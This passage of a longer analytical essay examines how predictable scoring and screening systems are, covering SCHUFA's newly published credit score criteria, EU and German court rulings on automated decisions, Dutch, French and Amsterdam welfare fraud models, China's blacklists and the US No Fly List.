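The new score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA shows the consumer and the company the same figure. It adds up points for twelve criteria, each with a fixed scale that does not depend on the others. The criteria do not include age or sex, although SCHUFA held both as part of its general data under the old system.

Dora, a hypothetical 26-year-old, moved to Leipzig for a job four months ago. Since then she has signed a phone contract and, in a different month, bought a sofa on account. Both companies checked her credit with SCHUFA. She has never missed a payment.

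| Criterion | Possible points | Dora's record | Her points | How the points can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 | A settled default scores 100, then 135 after one year and 152 after two |
| Oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Current account with overdraft, four years old | 23 | Only with time: 49 at ten years, 69 at twenty |
| Oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 | A new card scores 0 for six months and reaches 81 after 15 years |
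| Time at current address | 0–94 | Four months | 0 | Only with time: 6 at seven months, 63 at ten years, 94 at twenty |
| Newest credit line | 0–36 | None | 36 | A new one scores 0 for a year; the full 36 return after two |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, last 12 months | 0–117 | None | 117 | One leaves 82, two leave 44, three or more leave 0 |
| Enquiries by companies other than banks, last 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 | None or one scores 99, three score 40, four or more score 0 |
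| Instalment loans taken out, last 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 | Three or more leave 0 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 | More than six years scores 0; three years or less scores 61 |
| Instalment loan status | 0–19 | Never had one | 9 | An open loan scores 0, a repaid one 19 |
| Property loan or guarantee | 0–55 | None | 0 | Rises to 55 with a mortgage, or by guaranteeing somebody else's |
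| Identity check | 0–38 | Done by her bank | 38 | Rises to 38 as soon as a company reports a check |
| Total | 100–999 | | 709 | |

Expatica, a website for foreigners in Germany, puts the start of the top band at 776 points, so Dora is 67 short. She can see why and plan ahead. If she doesn't move and no new company checks her, in a year both enquiries will be more than a year old and she will regain 28 points. She will also gain at least 6 for her address, bringing her to at least 743.

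Otherwise, she mostly has to wait. The ages of her bank contract, credit card and address are together worth up to 244 points. Another 282 points depend on her going twelve months without taking out instalment loans or having banks and shops check her. Someone whose identity no company has confirmed can gain 38 points by opening an account at a bank that reports its identity check, though the new account may lower other parts of the score. SCHUFA updates scores at the start of each quarter, so even a quick change can take up to three months to appear.

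While a default is unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and instead tells the enquiring company that a default exists. Once the debt is paid, SCHUFA calculates a score again, but the default stays on file for three years.

Dora can also use the table to work out effects she would probably have guessed wrong, such as what happens if she gets a credit card to build up a history. SCHUFA counts the bank's enquiry and the new contract as one event if they fall within 28 days, and she loses 35 points for it. She loses another 24 because SCHUFA gives 24 points to people with no card and none to people with a brand-new one, so her score drops to 650. After a year the enquiry no longer counts and the card earns 23 points, one fewer than she had for no card. The card raises her score above its original level only after that, and earns 59 points in its fifth year. If she gets her first card this winter,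 her score will still be lower when she applies for a flat next spring.

Some of the point losses are surprising. Three separate applications for accounts or cards in one year lower a score by 117 points, slightly more than the 112 points lost for a default settled two years ago. A person who leaves a home of twenty years loses 94 points under SCHUFA's address criterion, even if she moves next door. SCHUFA's explanation is that, statistically, people who have recently moved run into payment difficulties more often.

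Dora therefore knows the factors in her score, their direction and their exact weight, which are among the things Ana might have known about hers. She does not know the threshold, because each company sets its own and many banks also look at income. She also cannot always foresee what will count. When she orders shoes on account, the shop decides whether to check her, and SCHUFA says only that this may depend on things like the amount or whether she is a new customer. In explaining the default criterion, SCHUFA also says that a debt collector's enquiry lowers the score for twelve months, but not by how many points.

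### When a score counts as a decision

European law made SCHUFA's old secrecy hard to maintain, though it did not order the company to publish this table. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation what data it holds on them, where the data came from and how it uses the data. For automated decisions, it also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can then generally give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to look at the case.

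The right to an explanation of the logic therefore applies only if someone has made an automated decision, and for years neither the banks nor SCHUFA would admit to making one. A bank that rejected a customer pointed to the SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had decided. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares this to a game of ping-pong with the rejected customer as the ball.

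The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the argument in principle on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, since the bank could not explain a formula it didn't have, and the bureau that had the formula would not be required to explain it.

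In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said the customer was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, how the firm had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed account of every computing step. The firm might satisfy the duty by telling her how much different data would have changed the outcome, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the firm believed that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy.

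Together, the rulings gave people a good explanation only if they could show that the score had been decisive, usually without seeing how the bank had reached its decision. Shortly before the German judgments of October 2026, Janal (2026) argued in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that the country's civil courts had mostly kept their old position and found new arguments for it.

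### The Federal Court judgments of October 21, 2026

In 2023, four people asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their scores under the old system. SCHUFA sent each of them a letter with the scores it had given to companies in the past year and a risk rating for each type of data, but it did not explain how it had weighed the ratings against each other. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden largely sided with the four in October 2025, and SCHUFA appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

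SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to Dresden. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) shows that the court's written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. If a score was decisive for a contract, SCHUFA must tell the person what rating it gave each type of data and how much each rating counted. It can't refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. The court also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

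It replaced that proof with a presumption, which Hubrig calls the lightning-and-thunder rule. If a phone company requests Dora's score on Monday and rejects her on Tuesday, the courts will now presume that the score caused the rejection, and she does not have to produce the company's internal memos.

The condition still applies, so the Dresden court must check whether each score decided anything. The Federal Court doubted whether the explanation right covers the base score, because SCHUFA calculated it only for consumers and no company acted on it. The court also found two parts of the claimants' requests too vague, and the claimants must rewrite them.

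Hubrig therefore sees the judgments as a defeat for people who want to know in advance how SCHUFA would weigh their data. On this reading, they have no right to a deeper explanation until they have lost out on a loan or a flat. A right that was supposed to give people control over their data then only helps them limit the damage afterwards.

This fairly describes what the court decided, and Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has read the decision the same way as German judges. On June 11, 2026, it annulled a ruling in favour of a man whose credit rating a mail-order company had looked up in 2019 and who had first asked for his data in April 2021. The lower court had thought it enough that such a rating could lead a shop to refuse payment by invoice. The credit bureau replied, with some sarcasm, that it did not owe an explanation just because it might "somehow,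 somewhere, at some time perhaps" have contributed to a decision. The high court agreed that a possibility was not enough and that someone must first establish that a decision about the man was actually made.

The courts' reading fits the structure of the GDPR, since Article 15 ties information about the logic to automated decisions. It fits the regulation's purpose less clearly, because the same provision also mentions the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which suggests that people should be told about consequences before they suffer them.

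The dispute still matters for SCHUFA, even though the weights of its new score are on its website. Dora can find out what a credit card will do to her score without using Article 15, but only because SCHUFA decided to publish the weights. The company describes its openness as voluntary, while Huertas notes that other observers think the European rulings had left it little choice. Either way, the Federal Court's reasoning gives her no general right to see the table. It would not help her against a competing bureau that doesn't publish its weights, or against SCHUFA if it replaced the table with something harder to read.

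### Section 37a

Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on November 20, 2026, might close part of this gap. It regulates which categories of data may go into a score and what the organisations behind the score must tell people, according to the Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), a written answer to questions from members of parliament. Since Article 22 allows automated decisions that national law authorises, such a provision can give scoring a firmer legal basis after the 2023 ruling. People still have to enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

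The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, had asked for more in its position paper *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*. It wanted the law to treat scores as decisive, so that consumers would not have to prove that they were, and to make bureaus disclose how strongly and in which direction each feature counts. It also wanted bureaus to notify people whenever a company reports a default. Such a notice, unlike a refusal letter, could reach people before they applied for anything. SCHUFA plans to add free notifications of a first negative entry to its online accounts.

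In June, when the section had passed but was not yet in force, vzbv listed questions that lawmakers still had to settle. Two of them directly affect predictability: how consumers can find out how their score will affect a loan or phone contract, and whether the new rules reliably cover every external credit score.

### Complaints about the new score

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) evaluates cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, the first months of the new system. These people were unhappy even though the points were published, which suggests that people want more from a credit score than predictability.

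Many people's ratings had fallen although nothing in their finances had changed. Some dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable". One man complained that the old system had raised his rating and the new one had lowered it sharply a day later. Another had a score of 695, with more than €300,000 available and no debts.

The man with the €300,000 could have used the table to find out where he lost points, since none of the twelve criteria measures savings. He objects to the rule itself, because he thinks it misjudges him. Much of the other criticism was also about the rules. People objected to losing points for moving house, for switching to a cheaper bank or electricity supplier, and for never having needed a credit card. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" asked one. They could make these objections because they understood the criteria, whereas under the old score they would have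 had to guess what the criteria were.

Other complaints do concern missing information. People who wrote to SCHUFA about a particular change received only general remarks about the method. One man who wanted to correct the recorded age of his address learned that he would first have to pay for an official certificate of residence, and SCHUFA did not tell him where the wrong date had come from. A published scale is of limited use to people who cannot get a wrong entry corrected. The German federal government told parliament that it had no information on how many credit bureau entries are wrong, so there is no German counterpart to the American figures on errors in credit files.

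Some people felt forced to arrange their lives around the score, which is the most important finding for predictability. They hesitated to change provider or sign a contract because it might affect their points. Advance notice makes this kind of adjustment possible, and whether it is a burden depends on what the score rewards. A person who pays her bills on time to protect her score benefits both herself and her creditors. But if she stays with an expensive bank for the same reason, she loses money every month without becoming more likely to repay a loan, and only the bank gains. Several complainants suspected that the criteria were intended to have this effect.

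The published scale suggests that some of this caution is unnecessary. The first enquiry each year from outside banking doesn't lower the score, so Dora could have signed her phone contract without losing a point if she had paid for the sofa at once. Comparing several accounts within 28 days lowers the score no more than applying for one. But changing banks can still lower it substantially. Dora would lose 35 points for the enquiry, and another 23 for the age of her old account if she closed it and it stopped counting.

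vzbv is clear about what these cases cannot establish. Advice centres record them because they are particularly striking, and nobody can infer from them how common such experiences are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. SCHUFA does offer figures for the whole population. It says that 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class after the change, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". If those shares hold for all 68 million people on file, more than five million dropped a class because the rule had changed and not because they had. Fuller's requirement that rules stay constant explains why they felt wronged, even though the change gave them a rule they could read.

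SCHUFA has responded to several of the other criticisms. It says it is working on a solution for people who switch contracts, and that it has reduced the weight of enquiries from 40% in the old bank score to about 20%. The published points are consistent with the new figure, as the two enquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999 points. Previously, SCHUFA could deduct points once for an enquiry and again for the contract that followed.

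SCHUFA told Jäger that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score. The table makes this plausible, since a newcomer with a year-old account, no card, a new address and an otherwise spotless record gets 726 points, more than Dora. However, moving from there into the top band is mainly a matter of growing older. One 22-year-old complained about this, saying that SCHUFA treated the ordinary circumstances of his age as risks. Age is no longer a criterion, but three of the criteria measure how long something has lasted, which puts young people at a disadvantage.

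### Who uses the new score, and how well it works

Dora's 709 points help her predict a company's decision only if the company uses the new score. SCHUFA said that about 25% of the companies that had bought its old industry scores were using the new one at launch, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching.

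Some banks already use the new score, including the Spanish bank BBVA, according to *The new SCHUFA score*, its guide for German customers. But a person who applies elsewhere may still be judged by an older score with secret weights, while her SCHUFA account shows her a different score that she can recalculate exactly. Christine Steffen, an adviser at the consumer centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, criticised this to Jäger, saying that people do not know during the transition which score a company is using. They can learn how the new score works before they apply, but the company may not use it.

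Reducing 250 data attributes to twelve could make SCHUFA's score worse at predicting defaults. SCHUFA says that accuracy remains high and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this. Huertas reports the claim without a figure and advises companies to check whether the simpler score still separates good risks from bad well enough, or whether they need additional data. The companies have good reason to check carefully, since they bear the losses. A quarter of them had switched by March 2026, with nearly three years left to do so. This is mild evidence that the simpler score is good enough for their purposes, but it doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, was lost.

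SCHUFA kept its old formula secret because it feared manipulation, but much of what the new table rewards is hard to fake. A person who has just moved cannot buy the points for having lived at an address for twenty years. The American practice of paying to be added to a stranger's credit card would not work with German current accounts, because SCHUFA ignores any account that a person uses but does not hold. Other points are easier to get. Guaranteeing a relative's mortgage earns 55 points under SCHUFA's property criterion, although it adds a debt that the guarantor might have to pay. Someone planning to apply for a loan can also gain points by paying for purchases immediately for a year, which keeps shops from checking her credit, whether or not she has become more reliable.

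Some of SCHUFA's advice for improving the score falls between becoming a better borrower and merely gaining points. SCHUFA suggests that people make their applications for accounts and cards within a short period. This makes nobody a better borrower, but it keeps people who are comparing offers from being scored as if they desperately needed credit. SCHUFA also advises people to choose a financial product and keep it for years, which may reflect stability or just a reluctance to lose points.

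It is not yet known how many people will use the table in these ways, and the score's design makes this slower to find out. For example, someone who got her first credit card on the day SCHUFA published the points would get 14 points for it in early December 2026, ten fewer than if she had never applied.

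## The Dutch SyRI system: a welfare fraud score kept secret

Dutch public bodies used Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to look for people who might be cheating on benefits, allowances or taxes. SCHUFA had kept its formula secret because it feared manipulation, and the Dutch government gave much the same reason for hiding SyRI's welfare fraud score. SCHUFA eventually published its points, but the government would not show how its score worked even to the judges who had to rule on it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the rules governing SyRI were not binding.

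Predictability is harder to defend in fraud detection than in lending. A bank has no reason to object if Carla learns that paying off $600 of debt will get her the loan, because she will then owe less. But a welfare office that explains how it detects fraud may only help people hide it better.

### From linked records to a risk report

Dutch authorities were linking records to detect welfare fraud long before SyRI had a legal basis. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Parliament approved the SyRI legislation years later without meaningful debate, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, and several legislators afterward had trouble remembering their part in it.

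Under that legislation, two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, could jointly ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI. The Hague District Court's judgment in the case, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), lists 17 categories of records these bodies could link. These included work, taxes, fines, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, permits, and whether a person had health insurance. The court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not use.

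A foundation that handled data for the municipalities collected the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then compared the coded records with a risk model, which had a cut-off score and a set of indicators, each worth a number of points. Indicators that described less likely circumstances were worth more points. When somebody scored above the cut-off, the foundation restored the person's identity and sent the data to the ministry. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then decided who was worth investigating, and the Minister issued a risk report on each of those people.

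The report went to the bodies that had asked for the project, and to the police or prosecutors if they requested it. It could stay in a register for two years. Officials could not penalise anyone based on the report alone, so they had to investigate first.

The authorities launched five SyRI projects from 2015 onwards, and the State confirmed in court that it had used the system only in so-called problem districts. The law required the Minister to announce each project in the Government Gazette. Municipalities could also send residents a model letter, as happened in the Rotterdam neighbourhoods of Bloemhof and Hillesluis. The letter named the bodies involved, said they would compare information they already held, and described what would follow a risk report. No law required anyone to send the letter or to tell people that a risk report about them existed. People could, however, ask to see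 what information the register held about them.

A resident who read the letter therefore knew about as much as Ana did when she knew only that a score existed.

### What the court decided

Several civil rights groups sued, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society.

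The requirement to act in accordance with the law includes foreseeability, which means the law must be clear enough for individuals to regulate their conduct by it. The European Court of Human Rights set out this test in 1979 in a case brought by the *Sunday Times*. The Dutch State said it could not disclose the risk model and indicators because citizens could then adjust their conduct. It was trying to prevent something very close to what the Convention requires laws to make possible.

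In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), a phone-tapping case, however, the European Court held that foreseeability does not entitle people to know when the police are likely to listen in so that they can adapt their behaviour. The law must make clear when the authorities may use such powers. If the same reasoning applied to SyRI, the State would have had to define its powers better but could have kept the indicators secret. The Hague court thought cases about secret surveillance could not guide it directly because SyRI was different. It left the foreseeability question open after finding that SyRI failed the necessity test.

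Applying that test, the judges accepted that benefit fraud cost the country hundreds of millions of euros, that fighting it was a legitimate aim, and that the government should use new technology to do so. But they objected that nobody outside the system could check how it worked. The State said SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and was not self-learning. The court assumed this was true for its ruling, but could not verify it because the State had not disclosed the model.

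The legislation did not specify which facts could justify suspicion. Its drafters had given a few examples, such as two benefit recipients who are registered at different addresses but live together, or somebody who rents several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles in a short time. The State did not explain what evidence supported these examples, and the court could not see how the inspectorate had tested the indicators. The court found it hard to understand how people could defend themselves against a risk report under these conditions, or how people whose data produced no report could know that the authorities had used the data properly.

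The judges also worried that the model might treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The analysts' review did not reassure them, because the analysts' criteria were secret too. No independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined. For these reasons, the court held that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough.

The court ruled against the legislation because it offered neither insight into the risk indicators nor "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". The court did not hold that the State must publish the indicators, so a future system could presumably keep them from the public if, say, an independent inspector examined them. The claimants had also asked for the risk models from two projects. The court refused because the claimants could request the models through the administrative courts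 and because nothing in its ruling obliged the State to hand them over.

The court also did not ban risk profiles or stop public bodies from sharing data under the more general part of the law. It found that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned, but did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR, which was the central question in the later SCHUFA case. The ruling protected residents from a system that nobody could check, but did not give them the right to learn in advance what would put them on its list.

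### The rule for claimants and the rule for investigators

The State's argument is strongest if we distinguish the conduct rule from the detection rule. The conduct rule forbids claiming benefits as a single person while living with an undeclared partner. The detection rule determines which records lead officials to check whether someone is doing this.

In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) distinguishes conduct rules, which are meant for the public, from decision rules, which are meant for officials. He imagines a society in which the two groups sit in soundproof rooms and each hears only its own rules. One of his examples is duress, the defence that a person committed a crime under threat. Some people may give in to threats too easily if they know about the defence, but without it judges must punish people who did what almost anybody would have done. In the imaginary society,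 the public hears only that the crime is forbidden, while judges hear that they should excuse those who acted under duress.

SyRI's indicators were decision rules for investigators, and the State wanted only officials to know them. Els, a hypothetical resident of Bloemhof, lives alone on social assistance. She can obey the conduct rule without knowing anything about lock-up garages or water meters. But if her boyfriend stays three nights a week, she needs to know whether that counts as living together. She couldn't learn this from a list of indicators, and the list might even mislead her into thinking that the arrangement is allowed as long as her records look normal. But a claimant who is hiding a partner already knows she is breaking the rule, and she could use the list to see which records she needs to keep looking normal.

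So an honest claimant can obey the law without knowing the detection rule, but secrecy may still harm her. Dan-Cohen points out that when a secret decision rule is more lenient than the conduct rule, people are unlikely to complain about escaping a punishment they expected. With SyRI the surprise is unwelcome, because Els can follow the conduct rule and still have investigators come to her door. Dan-Cohen also limits his claims to criminal law. He concludes that sending different messages to officials and the public is compatible with the rule of law, but he thinks it leaves moral dilemmas unresolved.

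He adds in a footnote that the public might work out secret decision rules from the pattern of decisions. The residents SyRI screened had little chance of this, since most people with a risk report would not have known they had one.

### Innocent people who match the pattern

Suppose the authorities revive the water check. Els uses very little water in her flat because she spends her days at her mother's home, where she looks after her mother, eats and showers. To an investigator, she looks like someone who really lives with a partner elsewhere.

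Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 of the 10,000 claimants in her district have an undeclared partner, and that 20% of them use very little water, compared with 2% of everyone else. The check then flags 60 cheats and 194 honest people, so about three-quarters of those it flags have done nothing wrong. A rare indicator can therefore be ten times as common among cheats and still mostly flag innocent people. Els already obeys the law, but that doesn't protect her from being flagged.

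If the authorities published the indicator, Els could avoid the flag only by gaming it, for example by running the tap for an hour every evening, and the 60 cheats could do the same. A letter asking about her water use before anybody investigates, and an official who will accept an explanation, would help her more, and neither requires disclosing the indicator in advance. *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration* (Nouws and Dobbe, 2024) treats unpredictable rules and the inability to contest decisions as separate forms of arbitrary power. For an innocent person in Els's position, the inability to contest may well be more serious.

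Some models leave people with nothing to adjust. In 2017, Rotterdam began using its own machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model after nearly two years of requests and negotiations. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and combined them in 500 decision trees. To test the effect of gender, the reporters scored everyone in the training data once as a man and once as a woman, leaving all other inputs unchanged. They found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people short of money, among others.

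They could not establish whether the model was also wrong about these groups more often, because they did not have investigation results for each group. The city's own evaluation showed that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks found a problem in 20 of every 100 cases, checks on people the model chose would find a problem in about 30, and the other 70 people would be investigated without any problem being found. Some investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes during home visits.

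The fear that people will game the score doesn't justify secrecy about the model's use of age, because nobody can change their age. Nor does it justify hiding the model from judges or auditors, or preventing people from learning afterwards that it had flagged them. According to an account republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, auditors noted that Rotterdam's welfare recipients couldn't find out whether they had been flagged. The city paused the model in 2021, and van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that it ended for good in 2023.

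### What officials feared in 2016

The Dutch State told the court that people would adjust their conduct, but the judgment records no evidence that anyone had. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who built or managed machine-learning systems for public bodies in five unnamed countries. The interviews took place in late 2016, when few people had much experience with such systems.

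An analyst at a tax agency was willing to disclose which sectors and sizes of business its fraud models covered, but feared that the models would become less useful if their weights were public. A contractor for a city police force described gangs that might send nine people through an application process to find a loophole for the tenth. But an analyst working on child abuse said that a system is much harder to game when it combines many kinds of information, as SyRI did.

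At another tax agency, the head of analytics kept the indicators from the agency's own auditors, worried that they might follow the indicators instead of the model's results when investigating. The auditors also collected the data for future models, so following the indicators would distort that data.

The accuracy of one police project's predictions collapsed in the first four weeks after patrols began to follow them. It was unclear whether criminals were responding or the police had caught the easiest targets. If criminals were responding, they could have been reacting to the patrols they saw on the street, without knowing anything about the model. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017), an earlier paper on the same interviews, concludes that most of the concern about gaming was "pre-emptive, rather than based on experience". The fear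 was reasonable, but these officials could not say how large the losses would be.

Veale also notes that the Dutch prison system published the weights of its model for predicting reoffending. The same government could therefore decide case by case whether to disclose how a model works. However, the reoffending model uses facts that offenders cannot change, so its publication does not prove that SyRI could safely have been open.

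### Two models whose details became public

Amsterdam tried to build a better system and was unusually open about it. Its model scored welfare applications on 15 features, which did not include gender or nationality, and referred those with a risk score above 0.56 for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that the city promptly handed over code and documents when the reporters asked in January 2023, and later ran tests for them on data it could not legally share.

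These tests measured how often the model was wrong about different groups, information that was missing in Rotterdam. Among applicants who did not need investigating, the first version flagged 44% of those without Dutch citizenship and 26% of Dutch citizens. The city then reweighted past cases in the training data until most of that difference disappeared. When it used the corrected model on real applications from June to August 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without being noticeably better at finding applications that deserved one. The city shelved the model that November.

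An Amsterdam applicant who knew all 15 features and the threshold could still have been wrongly flagged. Openness helped applicants mostly because it let others check the model's errors.

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, was slower to disclose its scoring model and did so under pressure. A coalition of campaign groups has been challenging its scoring of benefit recipients before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, since October 2024. On January 15, 2026, CNAF published the source code of its newest model. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) welcomes this but cites an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, according to the group, recognised discriminatory effects. The group reports that five days after publishing the code, CNAF filed a brief that still defended the secrecy of the current code. When La Quadrature du Net (2026)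 replied, CNAF had not disclosed the variables and weights of the earlier model, which was in use at the time of the decision the groups are challenging.

In April 2026 CNAF confirmed that the new model had been running since January and said it was meant to find underpayments as well as overpayments. Publication does not let families predict every check, because local offices also select files for inconsistencies or after reports from third parties (CNAF, 2026).

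In the French system, too, a detection rule could undermine a conduct rule. Families receive income declarations with the figures already filled in and can report that a figure is wrong. According to the minutes of an October 2025 ethics committee meeting (CNAF, 2025), such reports are rare and usually mistaken. A household that twice reports a figure €150 too high is 2.9 times as likely to belong to the group the model is meant to identify.

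A father whose employer really has overstated his wages ought to correct the figure, but if the model counts corrections against him, doing so makes a check more likely. If he knows this, he may leave the mistake alone and receive less than he is owed. Otherwise, he may correct it and face a check because he was honest. Publishing the rule lets him and others object to it, though that alone doesn't solve his problem. CNAF could then stop counting corrections that turn out to be right.

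### A published blacklist

China's blacklists show that people can know a rule well and still have good reason to fear it. The best-known list covers people who fail to comply with court judgments. The courts publish their names and bar them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets.

*Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (Engelmann, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analysed 194,829 records of behaviour on Beijing's official credit website and 942 reports on the national platform, Credit China. The authorities described punished behaviour much more precisely than rewarded behaviour, so a reader could learn fairly well what to avoid, but not what would earn official praise. The study covered what the authorities published, so it does not show how consistently they applied the rules.

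The rules have since become more uniform. In December 2020 China's State Council told agencies to blacklist and punish people only where laws or central policy allowed it. Since 2021 the central government has published national lists of the information agencies may record and the penalties they may impose. These changes make it harder for a local office to invent its own offences, which makes the system more predictable.

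Clear rules do not make the penalties milder or the underlying judgments fair. If a court orders a journalist to apologise for an accurate report about an official, the journalist can foresee exactly what the penalty for refusing will be. So can other journalists, and the clearer the rule is, the more easily they can avoid the blacklist by not writing such reports.

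## US watchlists and visa screening

US security agencies stop some people from flying, and since 2025 they have cancelled visas over what people said, but they give little indication beforehand of what leads to either. By contrast, a journalist on the Chinese blacklist knows which court order she defied and which tickets she can no longer buy. People have challenged both US practices in court, partly under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, the part of US constitutional law that comes closest to requiring predictability.

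### What fair notice requires

Under this doctrine, courts refuse to enforce a law so unclear that ordinary people must guess at its meaning. In *Khalil v. Trump* (2025), Judge Michael Farbiarz of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey explains that the doctrine has two purposes. It ensures that people have enough guidance to avoid the conduct that brings the penalty, and that officials have fixed standards so they don't end up writing the law themselves. Judges ask whether a reasonable person would have known that the law covered the conduct, regardless of whether anyone actually warned the person in the case.

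A law may still require some judgment. The Supreme Court upheld an ordinance against noise that disturbs school classes, because a protester outside a school can tell whether she is about to disturb one. But in 1914 it struck down a Kentucky law that let companies sell their goods jointly only at the price they would have fetched under fair competition, because nobody could work out what that price would have been.

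Courts tolerate the most vagueness in laws that regulate business, less in criminal laws, and the least in laws that affect free speech. The Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates* (1982) that a misunderstanding has less serious consequences when the penalty is civil, and that a business can be expected to read the regulations and ask the regulator what they mean. Courts therefore usually tolerate more vagueness in administrative measures than in criminal laws, but they can be stricter when a civil penalty is severe. Deportation is legally a civil matter, yet courts judge the laws behind it about as strictly as criminal laws because it can ruin a person's life.

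These cases are also hard to win because a person whose own conduct clearly falls under a law generally cannot challenge the law as unclear for other people.

### The No Fly List

The FBI runs the Terrorist Screening Center, which decides who may not board commercial flights to, from, within or over the United States. The ACLU, a civil liberties group whose lawyers represented people on the No Fly List, reports that the government has said the list had about 81,000 people on it in June 2016, including about 1,000 US citizens and legal residents.

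Ten people who had been unable to board their flights sued in 2010. A traveller could then complain to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), but its reply would neither confirm nor deny that he was on the No Fly List. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon held that this procedure violated due process. Since 2015, a listed traveller who complains has been able to find out that he is on the list and which criterion he met, and sometimes to get a summary of the evidence. He can get this explanation only after an airline has turned him away.

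To list someone, the Center needs a reasonable suspicion that the person poses a threat of at least one of the following:

- terrorism against an aircraft, an airline, passengers or aviation security;
- domestic terrorism against the US homeland;
- international terrorism against US government facilities abroad or their staff;
- any violent act of terrorism that the person is "operationally capable" of carrying out.

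These criteria describe what officials fear a person will do, but not the behaviour from which officials infer it. Four plaintiffs, all US citizens still on the list after the new procedure, argued that an ordinary person could only guess which lawful acts would count as signs of danger. They added that the criteria didn't specify how much risk amounts to a threat, and that the government had identified no behaviour that accurately predicts terrorism.

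The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their challenge. In *Kashem v. Barr*, Fisher (2019) wrote for the court that a rule isn't vague merely because it relies on a prediction. The Supreme Court had already let judges detain juveniles who posed a serious risk of committing another crime before their next hearing. It had also let juries in death penalty cases consider whether a defendant would remain a threat to society. Such predictions depend on too many variables to list in full, and they may consider lawful conduct, such as a child's situation at school.

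Fisher accepted that people can't tell from the criteria which associations, foreign travel or online activities are safe. "This is a valid concern," he wrote, and the Constitution may require more precision where that is practical. But the court didn't decide whether it was required here, because it found that each of the four men could have known that his alleged conduct would raise suspicion. According to the government, one had trained with weapons in Somalia and fought alongside militants, and another had used a known terrorist's website to call for bombings. The men disputed that they were a threat, and no court had established whether the allegations were true.

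The fourth man's letter said only that the government had concerns about "the nature and purpose" of his 2010 trip to Yemen. The judges read classified evidence and concluded that someone in his position had fair notice. He may well know why he is on the list if he did what that evidence alleges, but if the allegations are wrong, he cannot know what to deny. Other people who plan to visit Yemen cannot learn from his case what makes such a trip suspicious.

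### Penalties that depend on a prediction

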